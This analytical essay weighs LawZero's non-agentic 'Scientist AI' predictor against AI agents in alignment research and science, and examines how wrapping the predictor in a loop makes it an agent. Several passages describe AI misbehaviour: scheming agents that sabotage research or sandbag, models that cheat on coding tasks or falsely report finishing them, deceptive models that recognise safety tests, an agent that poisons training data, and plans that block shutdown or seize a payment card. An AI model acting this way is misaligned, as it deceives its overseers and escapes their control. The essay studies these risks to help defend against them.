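Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of this rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring also said that people came up with every core idea they named for OpenAI's two latest Astra models. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep this lead for long.

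Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26% is partly an AI's judgement. Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had separate Claude models rate how automated each one was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

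Both companies' figures cover AI research in general, and alignment is a small part of it. In one week in July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for the AI-driven part. Safety research often needs less computing power than training large models, so these shares probably understate the effort. They also suggest that Anthropic's agents already work on safety.

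A predictor that only answered questions would struggle to compete with AI agents, because an alignment researcher usually wants someone to write the code, run the experiment and find out why it failed. However, agents' work needs checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents are still weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

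### Checking the research instead of doing it

How much a checker could add depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work. If an agent wrongly reports that a new training method halves cheating, someone who repeats the experiment will probably find the mistake, and experiments on AI models are fast. No experiment can be repeated to check an argument that some plan for controlling a superintelligence would work. People can only think about the argument, and their record of judging such arguments is poor. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about automating experimental work, and would use a great deal of it to develop ways of checking conceptual work.

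Repeating an experiment is better than forecasting whether the repeat would succeed. The predictor might still save money by helping researchers choose which experiments to repeat. Suppose 10 of 200 results are wrong and each experiment costs $5,000 to repeat. Repeating all 200 would cost $1 million. If nine of the ten wrong results were among the 40 that the predictor rated least likely to be right, repeating only those 40 experiments would cost $200,000. But an ordinary model can rank results too, so the predictor would add value only by ranking them better.

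Carlsmith also considers agents that scheme, or secretly work against their developers to gain power. They might sabotage research or hold back their best ideas. The predictor would be more useful against sabotage, because it would have no reason to cover up a flaw. If an agent holds back, its work may have no flaw to find and just be worse than it could have been. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research was closer to holding back than to sabotage, though OpenAI found no evidence that it was strategic. Carlsmith considers it plausible that the first agents able to do alignment research well would not be schemers, and suggests that non-agentic systems might do some of the research.

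Agents that aren't scheming can still produce misleading research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task 29% of the time.

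They are especially concerned about the final safety assessment, when a company combines all its evidence to estimate the probability that its next agent is not scheming. Results that share an assumption can all be wrong together. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being deceptive. An honest model passes every test. A deceptive one passes each test 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the tests, and always passes if it does. Someone who ignores the possibility of recognition will think that three passes reduce the chance of deception to 0.8%. If there is a 10% chance that a deceptive model would recognise the tests, the correct figure is 9.7%. Seven more passes would reduce the mistaken estimate to about one in ten million, but the correct one only to 9.1%.

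This kind of assessment seems to be the best use of the predictor in alignment research, because a company needs a calibrated probability and the predictor produces one. The explainer could propose the hypothesis "the model recognises tests", and the predictor's probability would account for it being true or false. A company might also make only a few such assessments a year, so it could spend days of computing on each, whereas a guardrail has to answer within seconds.

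The predictor's 10% figure would still have to be accurate, and the explainer would have to suggest test recognition as a possibility. A researcher could also tell an ordinary model to look for shared assumptions and do the same arithmetic. The predictor's advantage would be that nobody had trained it to give reassuring answers. But if its estimate of how often models recognise tests were wrong, every assessment that relied on that estimate would be wrong in the same direction.

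### Methods that ordinary agents could use

Better calibration methods could be useful even if nobody finishes the predictor. OpenAI's agents complete about 46 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks, and researchers have to find out which ones. Suppose a better calibrated agent gave 30 of its 100 results a 90% chance of being right and the other 70 a 27% chance. About 27 of the 30 and 19 of the 70 would be right. Researchers could check the 30 quickly and spend most of their time on the other 70.

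One obstacle is that a language model assigns probabilities to words. When asked whether a bridge is safe, it may split its probability between "yes", "certainly" and "it is", which all mean the same thing. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to train a model to turn text into plain statements, each with a probability of being true. A developer could attach a model like this to an existing agent without building the rest of Scientist AI.

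Separating claims from facts, or contextualisation, could help agents that read untrusted material. An agent that recorded a line in an email as "the sender asks for the password" might be less likely to obey it. Ordinary training already makes some agents quite good at resisting such instructions, so the gain would probably be largest for those that resist them less well. But developers can't adopt contextualisation until someone works out how to do it.

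Consequence invariance would not transfer to agents, because developers reward them for results. Those rewards could also undo some of the improvement in calibration. Some of these methods would have drawbacks as well as benefits, because they would make agents more capable.

### Models that notice changes to their own activity

LawZero has already produced one by-product, an experiment on whether models notice changes to their internal activity. Its website summarises an early version, which covered models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models with up to 36 billion parameters.

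When strong enough dropout or random noise was applied to one of two sentences, every model picked the right sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

The models might have chosen the altered sentence whatever the question. To test this, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of strengths, the models could find the altered sentence and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly.

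In a harder test, the researchers showed the models one sentence and asked whether they had altered anything. When they had altered nothing, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise, though three of the eight did less well.

Naming the change was even harder. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, got better at naming both dropout and noise as the changes became stronger. One of them, Qwen3-32B, was strongly biased towards the answer "dropout". But when the researchers called the two changes "masking" and "jitter", it correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated label pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

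These models have some information about their own internal activity and can put it into words. This is much less than reporting what they know or want, since the changes were random and meaningless, and the models had no reason to lie about them. Fornasiere and colleagues also point out that a simple probe should be able to tell dropout from noise, so a developer could detect such changes without asking the model.

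In practice, the research is mostly useful as a warning that dropout could reveal to a model that it is being trained. Many developers have stopped using dropout, but Microsoft AI used it to train a recent large model. As far as the researchers know, the models they tested had not been trained with either change, and models that had might be better at noticing it. A developer can easily remove this clue by not using dropout, or by also using it in safety tests.

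This result is useful, and other companies can build on it now because the code is public. But the experiment did not need any part of Scientist AI. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had already published related work in 2025, showing that a model could sometimes identify concepts that researchers had inserted into its internal activity. Another group might have run LawZero's experiment fairly soon, so the added value is mainly that developers got the warning earlier.

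### Handing an unfinished design to AI researchers

If agents do more and more research, they could also take up plans that people have left unfinished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that this makes such plans valuable even if people would need decades to complete them. People can direct an agent towards a line of research more easily if someone has already defined the problem. Bengio and colleagues have done this for contextualisation by setting out what a method must do.

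Commenters on the essay raise several objections. Someone has to choose to spend agents' time on the plan, and the heads of AI companies may not be interested. One commenter replies that outside researchers could direct publicly available agents themselves. Training a full predictor from scratch would still take a great deal of computing power, though. Work on a distant plan also takes time away from problems with today's models, and a mistaken plan could lead agents in the wrong direction. One critic guesses that if powerful AI is coming soon, long-term research is about 90% less useful.

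An objection to Scientist AI that is harder to answer is that if researchers want an honest predictor because they can't trust an agent to design its successor, it isn't clear why they should trust an agent to design the predictor. An agent that prepared the training data could mark a few false claims as facts. If people checked 3,000 random records and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.1%. In a set of a billion records, that still allows up to about a million errors, and an agent that wanted to do harm would put them where they mattered most.

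Agents could more safely take on the parts of the design that people can check easily. For example, an agent could write software to contextualise a few thousand medical papers, and doctors could compare a sample with the originals before anyone trained a model on the contextualised versions. But the better agents become at this kind of work, the sooner they could do it without LawZero's plan. If they could finish the software in two months with the plan and three without it, the plan would save a month.

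## What it could contribute to science when agents also do science

Helping scientists is the use of Scientist AI that depends least on agents existing. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a system that only estimates probabilities could speed up research, even research that needs experiments, because people could run the experiments it suggested. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists medicine, climate change and cybersecurity among the fields that might benefit. But if nobody restricts agents, a scientist can also give the whole problem to an agent. The predictor is then worth using only if it does something better than the agent or helps the agent do its work.

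### Choosing the most informative experiment

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The system proposes several theories that could explain the existing data and gives each a probability. It then suggests an experiment that should help distinguish between them. People run the experiment, and the system uses the result to update the probabilities before suggesting another.

The best experiment is the one that should reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. For two theories, A and B, and an experiment with two possible outcomes, the standard measure is

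information gain = H(p) − [P(A) × H(a) + P(B) × H(b)],

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the theories, a and b are the chances of a positive result under each theory, and p is the overall chance of a positive result. H measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose patients on a hospital ward keep catching the same infection, which is equally likely to be spreading through the taps or on the hands of staff. The hospital could turn off the taps for a fortnight and bring in bottled water. In this invented example, cases have a 90% chance of falling if the taps are to blame and a 10% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of a fall is 50%, so the uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. If the hospital knew the source, the uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits in either case, so the test should provide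 about 0.53 bits of information about the source on average.

The hospital could instead swab the floor for the bacterium. If the chance of finding it is 60% under the taps theory and 50% under the hands theory, each swab would provide only about 0.007 bits of information on average. A fall in cases after the hospital turned off the taps would raise the probability of the taps theory from 50% to 90%, but a positive swab would raise it only to 55%. The hospital would need roughly 110 independent swabs to become as confident as it would after one fortnight without taps. Swabbing is therefore better only if each swab costs less than about a 110th as much as that fortnight.

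In real research there are too many possible experiments to list. Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose them, favouring those expected to yield more information. Calculating the expected information exactly would be slow, so another network would learn to estimate it from simulated cases. To simulate a case, the system would pick an experiment, draw a theory according to its probability, and predict a result assuming that theory is true. A guardrail would check the proposals, because the most informative experiment may be unethical. On the ward, for example, the fastest way to settle the question might be to infect a few patients deliberately.

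The method works only as well as its probabilities are accurate. If the real chances for the tap experiment were 60% and 50%, but the predictor gave 90% and 10%, the hospital would run an almost useless experiment and could end up 90% sure of a theory when it should be only 55% sure. If the real cause was contaminated soap and nobody had thought of it, the experiment would only move probability between two wrong theories. The formula also doesn't include how much anyone cares about the answer.

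An agent can use the same formula, since statisticians designed experiments this way long before Scientist AI. The predictor would add value only by supplying better probabilities.

Updating may be difficult for predictors as well as agents. Lee argued in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (May 2026) that scientists pick up hunches from their data that they can't put into words, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Anything it learns afterwards has to fit into a limited working memory. The Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between questions. Its outer code could supply the latest results with each question, but the predictor would learn new patterns from them only if its developers trained it again.

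### Narrow predictors already at work

Scientists already use a lot of non-agentic AI, nearly all of it narrow. The most famous example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures, and by late 2025 Google DeepMind counted over three million users. AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. When Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data in 2023, many matched remarkably closely, but some parts with very high scores were wrong.

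Weather forecasters express confidence better. They run many slightly different forecasts, and if 15 out of 50 produce rain, they put the chance of rain at about 30%. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared an AI model called GenCast with the leading system of this kind, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Forecasters find out within days whether it rained, so they can constantly check and correct their calibration.

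In genetics, small specialised models can beat much larger ones. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that GPN-Star, a DNA model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one nearly 200 times its size. Models like this typically score a mutation by how unusual it looks given evolutionary history. A doctor can't read that score as the probability that the mutation causes disease, so someone has to work out how to convert it. These tools are nonetheless common in industry. NVIDIA says that 18 of the 20 largest drug companies use BioNeMo, its platform for biological AI.

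A general predictor is unlikely to replace any of these systems. A laboratory that wants the shape of a protein will use AlphaFold or one of its rivals. It might then ask Scientist AI whether to trust the result, because narrow systems can be very confident about inputs they weren't built to handle. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes a 2015 experiment in which an image classifier labelled random static a robin with more than 99.5% certainty. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a general predictor to train narrow ones limited to a single field, but those would have to compete with specialised models that already work well.

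### Agents as customers

Agents don't necessarily replace narrow predictors and often use them, for example in protein design. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein, and researchers look for small proteins, called binders, that do this. Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies* says that scientists looking for a useful antibody used to screen billions of candidates. BindCraft, released in 2024, runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse to design proteins that should attach to a chosen target, and for many targets it finds a suitable one within tens of attempts.

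Running such tools still took specialists days or weeks for each target, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. An agent can now do this work. It calls one model to generate a shape that fits the target, another to find a sequence that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor to check the result. It then discards designs that look weak and sends the rest to a laboratory.

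The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, and between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reached nearly 50% across 12 targets. Specialists already had similar tools, so the agent deserves some of the credit for the improvement, though it still needed the tools.

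More agents can therefore mean much more demand for predictors. Suppose a specialist makes 5,000 structure predictions for each of 25 targets a year, or 125,000 in total. If agents take over the work and cover 1,000 targets a year, the total rises to 5 million. Better agents may need fewer predictions per target, but only a 40-fold reduction would cancel out the increase.

A predictor can also be essential to the rest of a project. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, describes a project in which researchers used AI to generate new genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They needed to discard genomes with missing genes, but none of six widely used programs could find all 11 genes even in the natural virus, because some of its genes overlap. The researchers had to build their own gene predictor before they could filter the designs.

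These examples support the case for narrow predictors more than the case for Scientist AI. But an agent choosing between three explanations for a failed experiment, for example, has no specialised tool to call. It would have a reason to consult a general predictor such as Scientist AI only if the predictor's answers were better than the agent's own guesses, or if someone wanted a second opinion from a system with no stake in the project.

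### What agents discovered in 2026

AI agents, the alternative to a non-agentic predictor in science, have become very strong. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with Claude and says it was far ahead near the end. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts the hypothesis among hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

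A predictor that only gave probabilities could have added very little here. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A 99% probability from Scientist AI would have surprised nobody, and mathematicians would still have needed a proof. Its explainer might have suggested useful intermediate steps, but finding a proof takes a long search with many dead ends, which agents are good at.

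About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents listed over 200,000 genes for the same type of enzyme and narrowed them down to 20 for further study. One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes, an arrangement like that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

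Credit for this discovery is in dispute. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work.

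Ordinary software could have queried a predictor about each of the 200,000 genes, but only after someone thought to ask about repeats. The predictor looks more useful for the next step, because nobody knows what the enzyme system does. It might defend against rival viruses, help the virus copy itself or do something else. Biologists have to decide which possibility to test first, and the research cycle is meant for decisions of this kind.

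An agent has less of an advantage at this stage because human scientists carry out all of Anthropic's experiments. Claude, like Scientist AI, can only suggest what they should do. Gwern argues that agents learn more because they choose their own experiments, but this argument is weaker when both systems have to wait weeks for people to finish the laboratory work. It would be stronger if agents ran the equipment, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out.

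### Why Lean became more valuable

Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. A mathematician who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 40 hours a week would need more than 20 years to read it, but the Lean community confirmed it in a day.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from basic axioms. The kernel does not assess whether a theorem is interesting or likely to be true, and it rejects any proof with a missing step, even one by a famous mathematician. Kernels can have bugs, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

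The checkers also had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself, not a slightly different statement. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several kernels then checked the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of these kernels have themselves been proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. The checkers worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

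Lean is more than ten years old, but it once took a lot of work to use because someone had to write out every step that a human reader would have taken for granted. Major projects needed teams of volunteers, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one such project, on a theorem about prime numbers, that moved forward slowly as software engineers worked on it for a few hours at weekends.

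Agents removed most of this burden, and they also produced far more mathematics than people could read. Both changes made Lean more useful, even though its kernel did the same simple job as before. Lean is the best precedent for non-agentic AI in a future where agents are never restricted. A trustworthy checker can become more valuable as agents improve, because there is more to check and fewer people who can check it. Lean was also cheap to support. According to Lean's own timeline, a US$10 million donation in July 2025 paid for the language's development and a new initiative to expand Mathlib.

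But Scientist AI would be a very different kind of checker. People trust the kernel largely because it is small enough to read, while the predictor would be an enormous neural network. A Lean proof contains everything needed to check it, but a claim about a new drug depends on facts outside the document. Lean also gives a definite answer, whereas the predictor might give a 93% chance that the claim is right. The precedent makes it plausible that people will want more checkers, but no more likely that LawZero can build one they can trust as much.

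Even in mathematics, checking a proof does not explain it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands Alpöge's proof. A predictor that scored readable intermediate statements might help people understand such a proof, but an agent could also write an explanation, and mathematicians could use Lean to check its individual steps.

### Research that no machine can check

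Most of science has nothing like Lean. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI's abilities are growing much faster than people's ability to check them, and calls for public testing tools that include formal reasoning. Formal reasoning would help with software and parts of engineering, but no program can prove from axioms that a drug is safe.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. Training is probably part of the reason. If a program can check the answer, developers can automatically reward a model for getting it right, millions of times. They have no easy way to do this for a good choice of research question.

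Kapoor and Narayanan had already helped to test this directly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, US$3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

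The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault for them. This surprised the human experts, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned those ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget.

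This evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between engineering and judgement may now be smaller.

### How well calibrated ordinary models are

The case for a new kind of predictor is stronger if ordinary models are badly calibrated. Early in 2025, Phan and colleagues tested leading models on very hard academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and asked how confident they were in each answer. None of the models got more than 15% right, but they were usually sure of their answers, and all had calibration errors above 70 percentage points.

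Those questions were chosen because models failed them, so the result looks worse than it would on ordinary work. Models do much better at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued.

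Some evidence supports LawZero's view that later training spoils calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably worse after further training. However, developers can change that training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models guess because guessing scores better on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. On a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and declined 52%, and its 26% wrong was about a third of o4-mini's error rate.

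All of these models are more than a year old. If developers have kept improving their models in this way, LawZero's predictor will have to compete with ordinary models that are much better calibrated than those of 2025.

### Would a better predictor have saved the papers?

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, ordinary AI reviewers had already found many of the problems. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. It flagged hand-picked test cases, for example, which a human expert also criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. A better calibrated reviewer might only have given them more good advice that they didn't follow.

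We also can't tell how good these reviewers were. Both papers deserved to be rejected, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

Better probabilities might have helped in two other ways. The AI reviewers listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. A predictor could have estimated how likely each fault was to overturn the main result. The predictor could also have stopped the agents from abandoning ideas so quickly. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being right, and a small test would succeed 30% of the time if the idea is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. After a failed test, the idea still has a 33% chance of being right, so the failure is little reason to give up on it.

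This would work only if the agent couldn't ignore the answer. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar, barring the agents from writing their papers for the first 48 hours unless another AI judged that they had explored enough. The code that runs the agent could enforce a stricter rule, such as never dropping an idea until the predictor puts its chance of success below 5%. An ordinary model might estimate that probability as well as the predictor does, but nobody has compared them.

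A predictor could be most valuable where agents produce more ideas than people can test. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the argument that clinical trials, which take years, limit medical progress more than drug discovery does. Suppose agents propose 1,000 drugs, of which 20 would work, and hospitals can test only ten. If the hospitals choose at random, they will probably find none that work. If a predictor can pick out 50 drugs that include 15 of the working ones, testing ten of those 50 should find about three. If the agents proposed only ten drugs, the hospitals could test them all without a predictor.

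To choose between drugs, the predictor only has to rank them well. Calibration matters when a company decides whether to run a trial at all. If a trial costs $50 million and a working drug is worth $400 million, the trial makes sense when the chance of success is above 12.5%. If the predictor gives 20% to drugs that succeed 5% of the time, a company that relies on it would run those trials and lose an average of $30 million on each. With weather forecasts, people could spot and correct an error like this within weeks, whichever system had made it. With drug trials it could take a decade, so a predictor that was well calibrated from the start would be worth much more than it would be in weather forecasting. But for the same reason, a company would have to wait years to find out whether LawZero's predictor was any better than an ordinary model.

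## Using the predictor inside agents, and the risk of making agents stronger

A system that can estimate whether a drug will work can also estimate whether a plan will succeed, and a fairly short program can turn those estimates into actions. LawZero hopes that agents built this way would be safer than today's. The danger is that other developers would use the better estimates but leave out whatever made the agents safe.

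### One turn of the loop

Bengio and colleagues described the conversion in 2025. Outside code asks the predictor what would achieve a goal, carries out the best answer, adds the result to the next question and asks again. Suppose a company has promised 200 heaters to a school by 8 a.m. on Monday, and the lorry carrying them breaks down on Friday. With invented figures, one turn of the loop would go like this:

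1. The outer code writes the goal as a statement that will turn out true or false, "the heaters are at the school by 8 a.m. on Monday". It adds the context, such as the lorry's position and the company's budget.
2. The explainer, or an ordinary language model, proposes actions. The code could wait for the repair, book a courier, or tell a haulage firm that the school has a medical emergency.
3. The predictor estimates the chance that each action achieves the goal. Waiting gets 40%, the courier 80% and the false emergency 90%.
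4. It also estimates the chance that each action harms someone. This is about 0.1% for the first two, but 15% for the false emergency, because the firm might delay somebody's medicine to help.
5. The company has set a limit of 1%, so the code discards the false emergency and books the courier.
6. The courier replies that it can't collect until Sunday night. The code adds this to the context as a claim by the courier, and the estimate falls from 80% to 55%. The code then starts another turn to look for something better.

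In symbols, the code picks the action a with the highest

Q(goal | context, do(a)), as long as Q(harm | context, do(a)) is below the limit.

The term do(a) means that the code makes the action happen, not just that it happened. People often book couriers when a delivery is already late, so past records may link couriers with late deliveries even though booking one helps. A predictor without this distinction would score booking a courier too low. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues includes training on questions that involve do(a).

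The predictor still answers one question at a time and keeps no memory, but the code that calls it in a loop supplies the goal, the memory and the ability to act. Together they make an agent, so the predictor's lack of memory no longer gives the protection it was supposed to.

The wording of the questions also matters. If the code instead asked what an experienced delivery manager would do next, the predictor would forecast a person's behaviour. If managers in this position often invent emergencies, an accurate forecast would include that. Asking about outcomes avoids copying people's motives, but the action with the best predicted outcome may still be harmful.

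### Goals that people can read

The 2025 paper presents Scientist AI as "a core building block for further advances", and the 2026 paper explains how it could be part of an agent. Any agency the system needs goes into explicit code that people can audit, and the predictor checks the code's proposed actions.

Today's agents also run in a loop of ordinary code, but reinforcement learning has trained further goals into their weights. If one of them invented an emergency, its developer would have to guess which rewards were responsible, retrain the model and test whether that worked. If the heater agent invented one, the developer would look for a bad estimate of harm or a badly chosen limit, and could change the limit in a minute.

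A company could also keep its existing agent. Bengio and colleagues allow the outer code to consult an untrusted agent as well as the predictor. The agent could suggest ideas in step 2, and the predictor could estimate the effects of each idea.

However, a goal that is easy to read can still have unexpected effects. Anyone can understand "increase sales" without knowing which plans will score highest. Some dangerous plans would score well for almost any goal. For example, the heaters are slightly more likely to arrive if nobody can switch the system off over the weekend, so an honest predictor would assign a slightly higher probability of success to a plan that prevents a shutdown.

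A forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, makes a related argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have, the best plan may be to let the tool act for itself, because it is one of those resources and an unusually effective one. In the heater example, the highest-scoring action might be to give the system the company's payment card and stop supervising it. The predictor could give this answer without a hidden motive. To prevent it, people have to include loss of control in the definition of harm.

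### What the safety theorem covers after conversion

The safety theorem is about what training produces, and putting a finished predictor in a loop doesn't change its weights. The argument that it probably has no goal of its own is therefore as strong as before. The heater company would have some reason to believe that the predictor isn't favouring couriers for a purpose of its own.

But the full safety case also requires that a perfect predictor would be safe behind the outer code for as long as it is used. That is more plausible when people read the answers and decide what to do than when code acts on thousands of answers a day. Even with perfect estimates, the agent could do damage if people chose the wrong goal, left out a harm or set the limit too high. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work.

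A developer could also undo the part that carries over by training the predictor on whether its agent succeeds. The heater agent can act only when the estimated harm is below 1%. A predictor that underestimates harm would let it finish more tasks, so rewarding finished tasks would favour underestimates. Bengio and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback brings back the pressure their design removes.

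Searching through many plans is risky even without any retraining. Suppose 1% of possible plans are dangerous and the predictor wrongly passes 4% of those. If the code scores 20 plans, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes is 0.8%. If it scores 5,000, the chance is about 86%. Dangerous plans often work well because they break limits that other plans stay within, so the code may well choose one that passed. The 2025 paper raises the same concern, that picking the plans most likely to succeed could have much the same effect as maximising a reward.

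The company could reduce this risk by taking the first acceptable plan with at least a 75% chance of success instead of looking for the best one. But a competitor whose code searched all 5,000 plans would probably deliver more heaters on time.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is based on this kind of competition. Gwern points out that human reviewers cause delays and can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", for example, people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. Players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

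Gwern sees something similar in American drone warfare, where the Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots and there were signs that the remaining human control was becoming a formality. These examples are less clear than chess, because a war has no score to show when a person's judgement has stopped helping.

By 2026 there is little doubt that companies want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. Gwern grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow this down. If agents are never restricted, liability and fear of accidents might still slow it down, but no law would stop companies from turning a predictor into an agent.

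In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent for military or commercial purposes. They said that technical measures alone could not prevent misuse and called for legislation and international treaties, some of which would be missing if AI agents were never restricted.

A developer could also convert the predictor by using it to reproduce an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper argues that a good predictor would contain everything needed to do this. The developer would give it the beginning of a sentence, ask for the probability that each possible word comes next, pick a word according to those probabilities and repeat. If this worked, the developer could then train the resulting model with reinforcement learning, like any other. The paper makes this argument to show that contextualisation loses no information, and doesn't test it, but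 the same steps could lead back to the kind of system LawZero wants to avoid.

Gwern recounts that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. The training that would break Scientist AI's safety argument might likewise add the most ability, so a developer might be tempted to use it.

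Gwern's argument explains why people build agents, but not why they would build them from LawZero's predictor. People already have agents, and would switch to agents built from the predictor only if those were better or cheaper.

### How much the research would strengthen agents

So far there isn't much to copy, because nobody has published a way to contextualise data at scale. If LawZero finds one, it could publish evidence that the predictor is safe while keeping the software, data and weights private. This would slow imitators but also make it harder for outsiders to check the safety claims.

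Keeping the weights secret would help less if LawZero sold access to the predictor, because a customer could build an agent by calling it in a loop without seeing the weights. The outer code could refuse suspicious questions, but it would have trouble identifying them, because a company checking an agent and a company running one on the predictor would both ask what would happen if the agent took a certain action.

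The harm from making agents stronger also depends on whether the leading developers lack the technique. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks has been rising by about 3.3 percentage points a month. If LawZero's methods added four points, they would advance OpenAI's agents by about five weeks at that pace. The advance would be smaller if OpenAI was about to develop something similar, and larger if the methods removed an obstacle that had held agents back for years.

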